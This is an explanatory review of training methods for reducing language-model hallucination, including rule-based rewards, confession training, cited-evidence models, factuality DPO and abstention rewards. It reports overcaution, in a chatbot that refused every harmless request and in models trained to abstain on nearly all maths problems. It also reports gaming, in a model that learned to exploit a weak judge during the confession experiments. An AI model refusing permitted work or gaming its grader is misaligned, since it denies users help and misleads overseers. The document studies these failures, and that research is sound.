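For LLaVA 1.5, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell by 44 percentage points, a relative fall of 80.7%. The last column comes from human evaluators, who checked 146 answers for every kind of error. The relative fall on that broader measure was 33.7%, and nearly half the answers still contained a hallucination.

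Most of the benefit depended on splitting the answers into single claims. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues had the judge rate whole descriptions. People agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs, and the trained model invented objects in 53.1% of its descriptions, hardly better than with no training. When the judge rated single claims, people agreed with 96.7% of the pairs, and the trained model invented objects in 20.6% of its descriptions. A yes-or-no question about a clock avoids the mix of true claims, false claims and style found in a whole description. This probably also explains how OmniLMM could improve while acting as its own judge.

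A model can invent fewer objects by mentioning less, but this doesn't help on AMBER, a test with yes-or-no questions about images. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy on AMBER rose from 73.5% to 76.8%, so the model did improve somewhat at telling what was in an image, though by far less than the fall in invented objects might suggest.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the judge was given the evidence. Splitting the answer to the piano question would give the judge a clear question ("Did Marlowe and Finch publish this article?") but no evidence to check it against. For open-domain claims, someone has to supply the documents.

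### Rules checked one by one

Developers have also split the standard for judging answers into separate rules, rather than splitting the answers themselves. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web, to follow 23 short rules. They showed each participant one rule, asked them to trick the chatbot into breaking it, and then asked whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train a *rule reward model*, which estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Sparrow both for answers that people preferred and for a low estimated chance of breaking the rules. The final version broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

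Glaese and colleagues describe Sparrow as "correct" instead of "honest" because their methods don't address honesty directly. The rules on correctness cover false statements that raters might otherwise overlook, such as a claim to have a body or to have done something in the real world. These claims are well suited to a rule because a rater can recognise them as false without looking anything up, unlike a wrong date.

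To support answers about ordinary facts, Sparrow could run a Google search and show the rater an excerpt as evidence. Raters judged the answer both plausible and supported by the excerpt 78% of the time. The other 22% weren't necessarily hallucinations, since an answer can be true even if the excerpt doesn't support it. Sparrow combined search, rules and human preferences, so the 78% doesn't show how much the rules helped.

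OpenAI's version hands the checking to a model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote a set of yes-or-no statements about an answer, which they call *propositions*. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability φ that each one is true. The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

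$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c)=R_{\text{preference}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where the first term comes from an ordinary reward model. To set the weights w, Mu and colleagues generated answers of known quality, such as a polite refusal, a preachy refusal and an answer with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse})-R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

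over pairs of these answers. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. With so few weights to fit, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The same method could penalize made-up facts. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives the answer citing Marlowe and Finch 1.5 and an honest answer without a citation 0.5, and a developer adds the proposition "cites a source that doesn't exist" with a weight of −2. If a grader with access to a library catalogue gives the proposition a 95% probability of being true, the fabricated answer's score drops to 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4, below the honest answer's. A grader working from memory might put the probability at only 30%, in which case the fabricated answer would score 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 and still rank above the honest one.

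Mu and colleagues wrote their rules to control refusals. Of their example propositions, only "helpful" involves accuracy. It applies to answers that are complete and accurate, and one of their examples is a set of instructions for building a bomb. They did not measure hallucination. They reported a score that rewards avoiding both unsafe content and refusals of harmless requests, on which training with rules scored 97.1 and training with human safety labels scored 91.7. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model trained with rules scored 74.4% and the model trained only for helpfulness scored 75.9%, so there is no sign that the rules made the model more knowledgeable.

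The paper's results also suggest that comparisons could teach a model to abstain too often. In the first version of the human safety data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they did as bad ones. These data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, yet the resulting chatbot refused every harmless request in the test set. A reward model could likewise learn that "I don't know" is always a good answer if that answer wins nearly every comparison in which it appears. A rule avoids this problem because the grader checks each answer the model produces during training and can penalise needless refusals directly.

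### What the developers ask for now

Anthropic's current constitution, from January 2026, sets much higher standards for truthfulness than the 2022 list did. Under it, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where relevant, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The answer about the piano would violate this because it presents a guess as a reference.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking has no numbers, so a model can't use it to decide whether to answer a question when it has a 50% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues point out that the harm an error does depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

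Both documents describe how their developers want a model to behave, and neither contains an experiment. A reader can use them to judge whether a particular answer failed the developer's own standard, but not as evidence that the standard has made such failures rarer.

### Learning the words for doubt

Some critics doubt that feedback could achieve this aim at all. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, argue that expressing the right amount of uncertainty takes introspection, which language models by themselves don't have. On their view, a model writes "I'm not sure" because those words are likely in that context. A model can give "I'm not sure" a very high probability, and it can also spread probability across several different answers that all sound confident.

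They cite two studies from 2023 in support. Cui and colleagues found that training for honesty could make models use more uncertain language. Krause and colleagues found that when confident wording matched correct answers, this was largely because the model got more answers right, and much less because it expressed doubt in the right places. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that with AI feedback, fewer people look at the answers, so someone is less likely to notice a false one.

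The claim about introspection is probably too strong, at least for reducing hallucination. A model's doubt only has to be more common when the model is wrong, whether or not it comes from introspection, and there is good evidence that models can do this. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated in practice, and the model that Kang and colleagues trained to abstain did so more often on unfamiliar questions.

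The objection applies more strongly to the judge, which sees the words "I'm not sure" but not the probabilities behind them. If it gives every hedged answer a bonus, the model gets the most reward by hedging everything, even what it knows, and its hedges carry no information. The bonus has to depend on whether the answer was right to teach the model anything about its own limits, so the judge needs the correct answer or a good way to find it.

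### Confessions

Admitting a fault usually lowers a model's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this problem. The model first answers the user as usual. It is then asked for a second output, the *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it took a shortcut.

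OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The announcement gives no separate figure for hallucination.

The 4.4% also appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of misbehavior cases in which the model failed to confess would then be higher, at 8.8% if it misbehaved in half of all cases and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth.

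Another experiment tested whether the model would also learn to cheat on the confession. OpenAI trained it with a weak judge scoring both its main answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of its failures. OpenAI argues that an honest account is easier to produce than a consistent false one. The company describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

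A confession doesn't stop the user from receiving a false answer, although a developer could use it to flag the answer. The method should work best when the model had some sign that it was guessing but left this out of the answer. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to detect its own mistake. Many hallucinations are mistakes of the second kind. If a model mistakes Marlowe and Finch for real authors, for example, it won't confess the error.

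## How can preference data be built so that the accurate answer wins?

RLHF and DPO teach a model to write the kind of answer that won its comparisons, so developers have tried to make accurate answers win. They have given the judge evidence, had a model correct its own answers, ranked answers by how many of their claims are true, and reversed the preference in pairs where the false answer had won.

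### Quotations for the rater

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser. The model could search, follow links and save quotations, which it then used to write its answer. It learned to browse from about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. Labellers then compared about 21,500 pairs of its answers. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

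The labellers didn't have to research anything. They judged whether each claim was *supported*, meaning that a reliable quoted source backed it or it was common knowledge. When choosing the better answer, they were to consider unsupported information first, then whether the answer addressed the question. InstructGPT's labellers had followed nearly the opposite priorities when they produced its training data.

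Each comparison took about ten minutes. For most of the project, labellers had to complete the claim-by-claim part in only 10% of comparisons, and the reward model was trained only on their final choices. Two labellers agreed 73% of the time, the same as for InstructGPT, although the questions and the way of counting ties may have differed.

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward score, a method called *best-of-n*. On questions from the Reddit forum ELI5, labellers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These percentages measure preference rather than accuracy. Nakano and colleagues didn't test directly for hallucination on ELI5 because labellers found subtle cases hard to spot. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the answers were true and 54% were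 both true and informative, better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that had to back each answer with one quotation from a web page. The software restricted quotations to text that appeared word for word in the source, so the model couldn't invent them. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to show the answer was true. The table gives the share of answers that passed both tests, on 115 short factual questions and 121 questions from ELI5.

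| How GopherCite produced the answer | Short questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning alone added about 10 points, but each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. Choosing among many answers from the supervised model added more. The reward model had learned to recognise well-supported answers, but it was more useful for selecting answers than for training the model to write them. The pattern was the same in WebGPT. Compared with a single answer from the supervised model, labellers preferred the reward model's top choice from 64 answers 68% of the time, and an answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning only 58% of the time.

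A system can also use reward scores to decide when to abstain. Menick and colleagues replaced any GopherCite answer that scored below a threshold with "I don't know". When GopherCite answered every short question, 80% of its answers passed and 20% failed. When it answered only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of those answers passed. It therefore gave failing answers to at most 7% of all the questions, but it also gave passing answers to fewer of them, between 63% and 70%.

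### Red Bull gives you wings

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer plausible and supported. Across TruthfulQA, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers passed those two tests, but only 22.2% were true and informative. The underlying model, Gopher, scored 21.2% without quotations.

The requirement to quote contributed to this failure. Few web pages deny that an energy drink makes people grow wings, so GopherCite had little to quote in support of the correct answer. It did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because it could find an article debunking that myth.

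Nakano and colleagues asked labellers to rate how trustworthy the sources were, while Menick and colleagues passed on whatever Google returned. This may be one reason WebGPT did so much better on TruthfulQA, though its ability to combine several quotations in an answer may also have helped. WebGPT still sometimes relied on poor sources, and it answered one TruthfulQA question by claiming that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

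A genuine quotation from a good source can still mislead, for example if an answer cites one study and leaves out several that failed to replicate it. GopherCite's reward model received only the chosen quotation, not the rest of the page, so it could not detect this. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that labellers will find convincing. They also found that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, and that its citations made it look more authoritative. They suggest training models to search for evidence on both sides of a claim.

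*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) describes giving evidence to the reward model. Annotators compared two answers about an image and picked the more hallucinated one. The reward model also received extra facts, such as captions of the image and the correct options for multiple-choice questions, which should make it harder for the policy to earn a high score by plausibly describing something that isn't in the image. The trained model did 60% better than other baselines on MMHal-Bench, a test the same researchers built to penalise hallucination. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the captions helped.

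### Rewriting an answer to make a pair

A model can also produce both answers in a comparison. For closed-domain hallucinations, OpenAI had GPT-4 answer a prompt, list the hallucinations in its answer, and rewrite the answer without them. OpenAI then trained the reward model on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with the rewrite as the preferred answer.

When the model compares the summary that wrongly claimed TechCorp had beaten expectations with the article, it lists that claim as an error and changes "beat" to "missed". The original and revised summaries then differ almost only in that fact, so the reward model can't tell them apart by tone or length. Pairs of independently written answers rarely isolate an error so well. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the model learns to imitate its revisions but doesn't learn from comparing them directly with the drafts.

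The method depends on the model finding the error, which is much easier with the article in the prompt than from memory. A rewrite can also remove an error by deleting the sentence that contains it, and many such pairs could teach the reward model to favour shorter answers.

On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. But GPT-4 was also a more capable model, so these figures don't show how much the preference pairs contributed. OpenAI used both GPT-4 and human evaluators to judge closed-domain hallucinations. If GPT-4 misses a type of error when it makes the pairs, it may also miss it when it grades the results.

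### Ranking biographies by their claims

Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) replaced human checking with automatic scores.

The first score, FactScore, uses retrieval. GPT-3.5 splits a biography into individual claims, and a smaller model checks each one against the subject's Wikipedia article. The score is the share of claims that the article supports. The method needs a good reference article.

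The second score uses only a model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" Llama 1 7B, an open model, answers the question 20 times, and the researchers group together answers with the same meaning. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the claim's score is either the largest share or

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

which is the chance of a correct answer if the model is calibrated and samples its answers. If it says 1955 in 70% of cases and 1953 in 30%, the two versions of the score are 0.7 and 0.58. The biography's score is the average over its claims.

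A claim can get a low score because the question was vague. For example, "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could produce both "the cello" and "basketball".

Under either formula, a biography that gives 1955 and one that gives 1953 get the same score for this claim, because the score depends on how much the 20 answers agree, not on which date the biography gives. Training on this score therefore affects which facts the model includes more than which answers it gives. The model learns to include facts on which its answers agree and to leave out birthdays on which they vary.

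For training, Tian and colleagues took ten biographies of each of 288 well-known people, all written by Llama 1 7B. This gave 45 pairs per person, or 12,960 in total, minus ties. They marked the higher-scoring biography in each pair as preferred. They did the same for questions about 150 medical conditions, with six answers to each question. They then fine-tuned models on all the answers and applied DPO to the pairs.

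The table compares the results for Llama 2 7B with those for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with ordinary RLHF. The error rate here is the share of *claims* that are wrong, and the confidence score is the version that uses the largest share.

| Model | Biographies: correct / wrong claims | Error rate | Medical answers: correct / wrong claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 31.3% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 37.3% |
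| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 22.6% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 38.1% |
| DPO, retrieval score | 19.3 / 2.8 | 12.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 19.1% |
| DPO, confidence score | 11.7 / 3.5 | 21.7% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 29.4% |

Tian and colleagues report that the retrieval score reduced the error rate by 53% on biographies and 50% on medical questions, compared with Llama-2-Chat. The medical figure matches the table, but the error rate on biographies fell from 22.6% to 12.0%, which is a reduction of 47%. The published 53% may be the share of the error rate that remained, since 12.0 is 53% of 22.6.

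### Shorter and vaguer answers

Both scores are averages, so a response doesn't score higher just for saying more. A biography with 20 correct claims and four wrong ones scores 0.83 and loses to one with only five claims, all correct, which scores 1. Vague claims are also safer, because a claim that someone was born in California is less likely to be wrong than a claim that she was born in Sacramento.

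The model trained with the retrieval score made more correct claims than the supervised model it came from, on both tasks. On biographies, it made slightly fewer correct claims than Llama-2-Chat but less than half as many errors. The model trained with the confidence score made 45% fewer correct claims on biographies than Llama-2-Chat and had nearly the same error rate, so its biographies had fewer errors mainly because they made fewer claims.

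A sample biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig has flaws that the numbers don't show. After training with the retrieval score, Llama 1 7B credited her with an Oscar nomination for Best Actress for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed and didn't appear in. It also listed *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice, first as films she starred in and then as films she directed. When GPT-4 compared 100 samples for fluency, it preferred the model trained with the retrieval score to the supervised model only 33% of the time, compared with 75% for the model trained with the confidence score.

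FactScore both chose the winners and graded the trained model, so the model might have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes without the scores revealing it. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check 25 outputs per model against Wikipedia. For Llama 1 7B, human-checked accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical answers. The sample is small, but the gains are much too large to be explained by the checker's errors alone. However, all the subjects had Wikipedia articles, so the experiment gives little evidence about obscure people, whose details a model is most likely to invent.

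### Swapping Sydney and Canberra

Most developers already have large sets of preference pairs and would rather correct them than start again. Chaduvula and colleagues designed a method called F-DPO to correct existing pairs. In their tests, five of seven models had a higher hallucination rate with standard DPO.

Each answer gets a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, let Δh = h_l − h_w. If Δh is negative, the false answer won, and the method swaps the two. The loss is then

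$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

With λ = 0, this is ordinary DPO. The extra term is a margin by which the factual answer has to win. It has no effect when both answers are factual or both contain hallucinations.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a labeller prefers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to "Canberra". The preferred answer is false (h_w = 1) and the rejected one is correct (h_l = 0), so Δh is −1. The method then swaps the two answers, which makes "Canberra" the preferred answer and changes Δh to +1. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, the loss before the first update, when m is 0, is −log σ(−10), or about 10, compared with 0.69 under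 ordinary DPO.

The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−β(m − λΔh)). At the start this is 0.5 for ordinary DPO and almost 1 with the margin. Once m has reached 20, the strength has fallen to 0.12 for ordinary DPO because the model now clearly favours "Canberra", but the margin keeps it at almost 1, so training continues to push the model strongly towards the true answer. This also explains why Chaduvula and colleagues saw little change between a λ of 50 and one of 100, since the update strength was already near its maximum at 50.

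They tested the swap and the margin separately on five models. The table gives hallucination rates.

| Model | Standard DPO | Swap only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

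The margin helps even without the swap, when the false answer is still the preferred one in some pairs. For those pairs Δh is −1, so the loss depends on m + 100 and is close to zero from the start. If the code follows the formula, they have almost no effect on training.

### What the judge counted as a hallucination

F-DPO cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%. GPT-4o-mini, which had also labelled the training data, was again the judge, and answers it scored below 5 out of 10 counted as hallucinations. On a sample of answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human scores.

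Two of the published examples suggest that GPT-4o-mini was grading more than factuality. In one, a user asks for help getting through a divorce without lawyers or the authorities noticing. The model trained with standard DPO complies, and GPT-4o-mini gives it 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer encourages illegal behaviour. In the other, a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The F-DPO model refuses and gets 9. Some of the measured fall in "hallucinations" could therefore come from the model refusing more harmful requests.

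Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on the main test before training is also strange. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, the same judge found hallucinations in only 1.7% of the model's answers before training and 3.0% after F-DPO. Before training, 49% of its answers to the main test were unhelpful, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval. Something about the main test clearly caused problems for this model, and false claims may have been only some of them.

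On the main test, all seven models had a lower hallucination rate with F-DPO than with standard DPO, and six had a lower rate than before the training. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, which rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. F-DPO also raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. That test has fixed answers, so errors in GPT-4o-mini's grading couldn't have affected the scores.

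However, the labels may discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Under the labelling prompt, GPT-4o-mini had to mark an answer as a hallucination if it was vague, incomplete or unverifiable. This stops a model from being rewarded for empty generalities, but "I don't know" is also incomplete. In a pair where "I don't know" was preferred to an invented date, both answers could have been labelled hallucinations, and the margin then wouldn't apply.

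### One false sentence in a good answer

When an answer is mostly right, a single label for the whole answer doesn't distinguish its true sentences from its false ones. If the biography of Gerwig won a comparison, DPO would make every sentence in it more likely, including the false one about Best Actress. It would also make every sentence in the losing biography less likely, even the true ones.

*Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling each sentence as true or false. DPO computes the log-probability of an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a developer can leave some tokens out of the sum. Mask-DPO includes only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one, so the model learns only from these. Reinforcement learning can use claim-level scores for a similar purpose.

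The method improved factuality on topics similar to those in training and on different ones. Adding new topics helped more than adding questions about the same ones. To explain this, *Mask-DPO* hypothesises that training on one topic also affects topics close to it, an idea that resembles Schulman's knowledge graph. Labelling every sentence takes more work than labelling whole answers, and it gives the judge more chances to be wrong.

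### Answers the model would never write

A preference pair can have the right winner and still teach a model very little. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" 60% of the time, "Sydney" 39% and "Melbourne" 1%, and the training pair prefers "Canberra" to "Melbourne". With β at 0.1, the model can reduce its loss on that pair from 0.69 to 0.49 by lowering the probability of "Melbourne" from 1% to 0.01%, while still answering "Sydney" 39% of the time.

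When the answers come from somewhere other than the model in training, the rejected ones may contain mistakes that model would never make. F-DPO's data, for example, include correct answers into which a language model had inserted two or three errors. If the preferred answers contain facts the model never learned, training on them may also teach it to guess, as Schulman argued for supervised examples.

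Pairs sampled from the model itself avoid both problems. The rejected answers contain mistakes the model makes, and the preferred ones contain only things it can already produce. Training on these pairs can make the model give the correct answer more often or leave out claims it usually gets wrong, but it can't teach the model a fact it never gets right.

Tian and colleagues' results are only partly consistent with this. All their pairs came from Llama 1 7B. When they applied DPO with the retrieval score to Llama-2-Chat, the error rate fell only from 22.6% to 17.9% on biographies and from 38.1% to 33.3% on medical questions. Llama-2-Chat writes longer biographies than Llama 1, so the pairs may have been a poor match for its own mistakes. Yet the Llama 2 model without RLHF improved even more than Llama 1 did with the same pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on Llama 1's answers may have helped by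 first making that model write more like Llama 1. Settling the question would require training Llama-2-Chat on pairs of its own answers and comparing the results.

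## How should a reward score a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know"?

A developer who knows the correct answers can give each outcome a number instead of ranking answers in pairs. The simplest rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, and it is the usual reward for training models on maths problems.

If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model does best by always guessing. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better even when p is 1%. Scoring right answers +1 and wrong ones −1 doesn't help if abstentions also get −1.

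Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether models learn this in practice in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models on maths problems with the 1-or-0 reward, then gave them questions that have no answer. In one, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem says the integers begin with 1. Without that detail there is no single solution, but a trained model assumed there were 18 integers and answered that 37 was erased.

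The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Training reduced how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on one set of unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. After training, the abstention rate was 1% or lower in eight of the twelve combinations of four models and three question sets. Shi and colleagues call this drop in abstention the hallucination tax.

### The break-even point

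Now let a wrong answer cost L points, with a right answer still worth 1 and an abstention 0. Answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0 when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right:

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Average reward for answering at 60% | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
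| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

L is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels out. At L = 3, a model that answers ten such questions gets six right and four wrong, and scores 6 − 12 = −6 points. It would have scored 0 by abstaining on all ten. Any positive L ranks the three outcomes as Schulman wanted, but the size of L determines when a model should stop guessing.

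Kalai and colleagues note that a developer can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 0 for a wrong answer and t = L/(1 + L) for an abstention, where L is the penalty being replaced. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know". GRPO produces the same training step from either version, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in offset or scale.

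### Four answers to one question

The value of p is unknown during training, but GRPO works without it by sampling several answers to the same question. If L is 1 and a group has one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from a two-valued reward that treats abstentions as wrong.

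| Response | Reward, three values | Advantage | Reward, two values | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.51 | +1 | +1.73 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | +0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong (each of two) | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

With three values, this group makes abstaining more likely. With two values, it makes abstaining exactly as unattractive as a wrong answer.

In general, let a group of G responses contain R right answers and W wrong ones, and let s be the standard deviation of its rewards. The mean reward is (R − LW)/G, so an abstention has an advantage of

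$$\hat A_{\text{abstain}}=\frac{LW-R}{G\,s}$$

This is positive when the share of right answers among the attempts, R/(R + W), is below L/(1 + L). At L = 1, that means wrong answers outnumber right ones. The rule is the same as the confidence threshold, with the model's success rate on this question in place of p. Nobody has to label the question as known or unknown beforehand, and if the model later learns the answer, training on the same question will start to push it towards answering.

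Wei and colleagues' TruthRL method uses this reward with L = 1. They call a group "anti-abstention" if it contains an abstention and at least one right answer. That is too broad, since the group in the table has a right answer and training still rewards its abstention. Wei and colleagues did find that abstentions became rarer in such groups during training, and more common in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions.

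Training also can't reinforce an abstention unless one appears in the group. If a model abstains on 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain an abstention. A model that rarely abstains because of the hallucination tax may therefore be slow to recover.

### TruthRL and its rivals

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages for each. They tested the models on CRAG and on three sets the models hadn't trained on: NaturalQuestions, where most questions need a single fact, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several. The models answered from memory in one condition and also received documents from a search (*retrieval*) in the other. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each answer with a reference answer.

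They compared TruthRL with the untrained models and six other methods:

- SFT on the reference answers.
- *R-Tuning*, a method published in 2024 that Wei and colleagues rebuilt for this comparison. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the reference answer to "I don't know" if none was right, and then ran SFT.
- *Rejection sampling fine-tuning* (RFT), which uses the same labels but has the model imitate its own reasoning instead of a bare answer.
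- RLHF.
- *Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback* (RLKF), which trains a model to refuse questions outside its knowledge.
- GRPO with the two-valued reward.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG. The abstention rates are what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Method | Accuracy, with retrieval | Hallucination | Abstention | Accuracy, from memory | Hallucination | Abstention |
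|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0.0% |
| RFT | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 48.1% | 11.5% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 32.2% | 32.8% | 35.0% |
| GRPO, two values | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
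| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

With retrieval, TruthRL more than halved the hallucination rate and raised accuracy by nearly 8 points. When the model answered from memory, the hallucination rate fell by 28 points and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The model abstained on 45% of the questions, but 70% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 47% before training.

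The two-valued reward is the best comparison for judging the effect of scoring abstentions as zero, because the rest of the training was the same. It produced the highest accuracy in both conditions and almost eliminated abstention. When the models answered from memory, accuracy was 4 points lower with the three-valued reward than with the two-valued one, and the hallucination rate was 41 points lower.

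The effect of RLHF depended on whether Llama had documents to read. With retrieval, RLHF lowered the average hallucination rate over the four tests from 54.1% to 49.6% and raised average accuracy from 37.7% to 42.9%. When Llama answered from memory, RLHF lowered hallucination only on CRAG. The average hallucination rate rose from 53.1% to 57.8%, and average accuracy fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. Wei and colleagues don't describe the preference data behind this baseline, so the result is weak evidence about RLHF in general.

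R-Tuning reduced hallucination, but it also lowered Llama's accuracy on CRAG by 14 points when the model answered from memory. Its worst result was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unlike the training questions. Before R-Tuning, the model solved 83.0% of them. Afterwards it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The model trained with TruthRL instead solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. Imitating "I don't know" seems to have taught the model to abstain on unfamiliar kinds of question whether or not it could answer them.

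Training on preference pairs also did worse than training with the TruthRL reward. In their DPO pairs, Wei and colleagues marked "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer if the model had never got the question right, and otherwise marked a right answer as better than a wrong one. The model was therefore not trained to abstain on a question it had got right even once in 256 attempts. With retrieval, Llama's average hallucination rate was 51.1% after DPO and 18.8% after TruthRL. Rebuilding the pairs with the updated model lowered the DPO rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

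### When the reward removes right answers

Accuracy rose only for Llama with retrieval. Averaged over the four tests, it fell by about 1 point for Llama answering from memory and for Qwen with retrieval, and by 4 points for Qwen answering from memory. Hallucination rates fell by 32 to 49 points.

The least favourable case is Qwen2.5 7B answering MuSiQue questions from memory. Its hallucination rate fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its accuracy fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%. It abstained on 91.1% of the questions, up from 15.4%.

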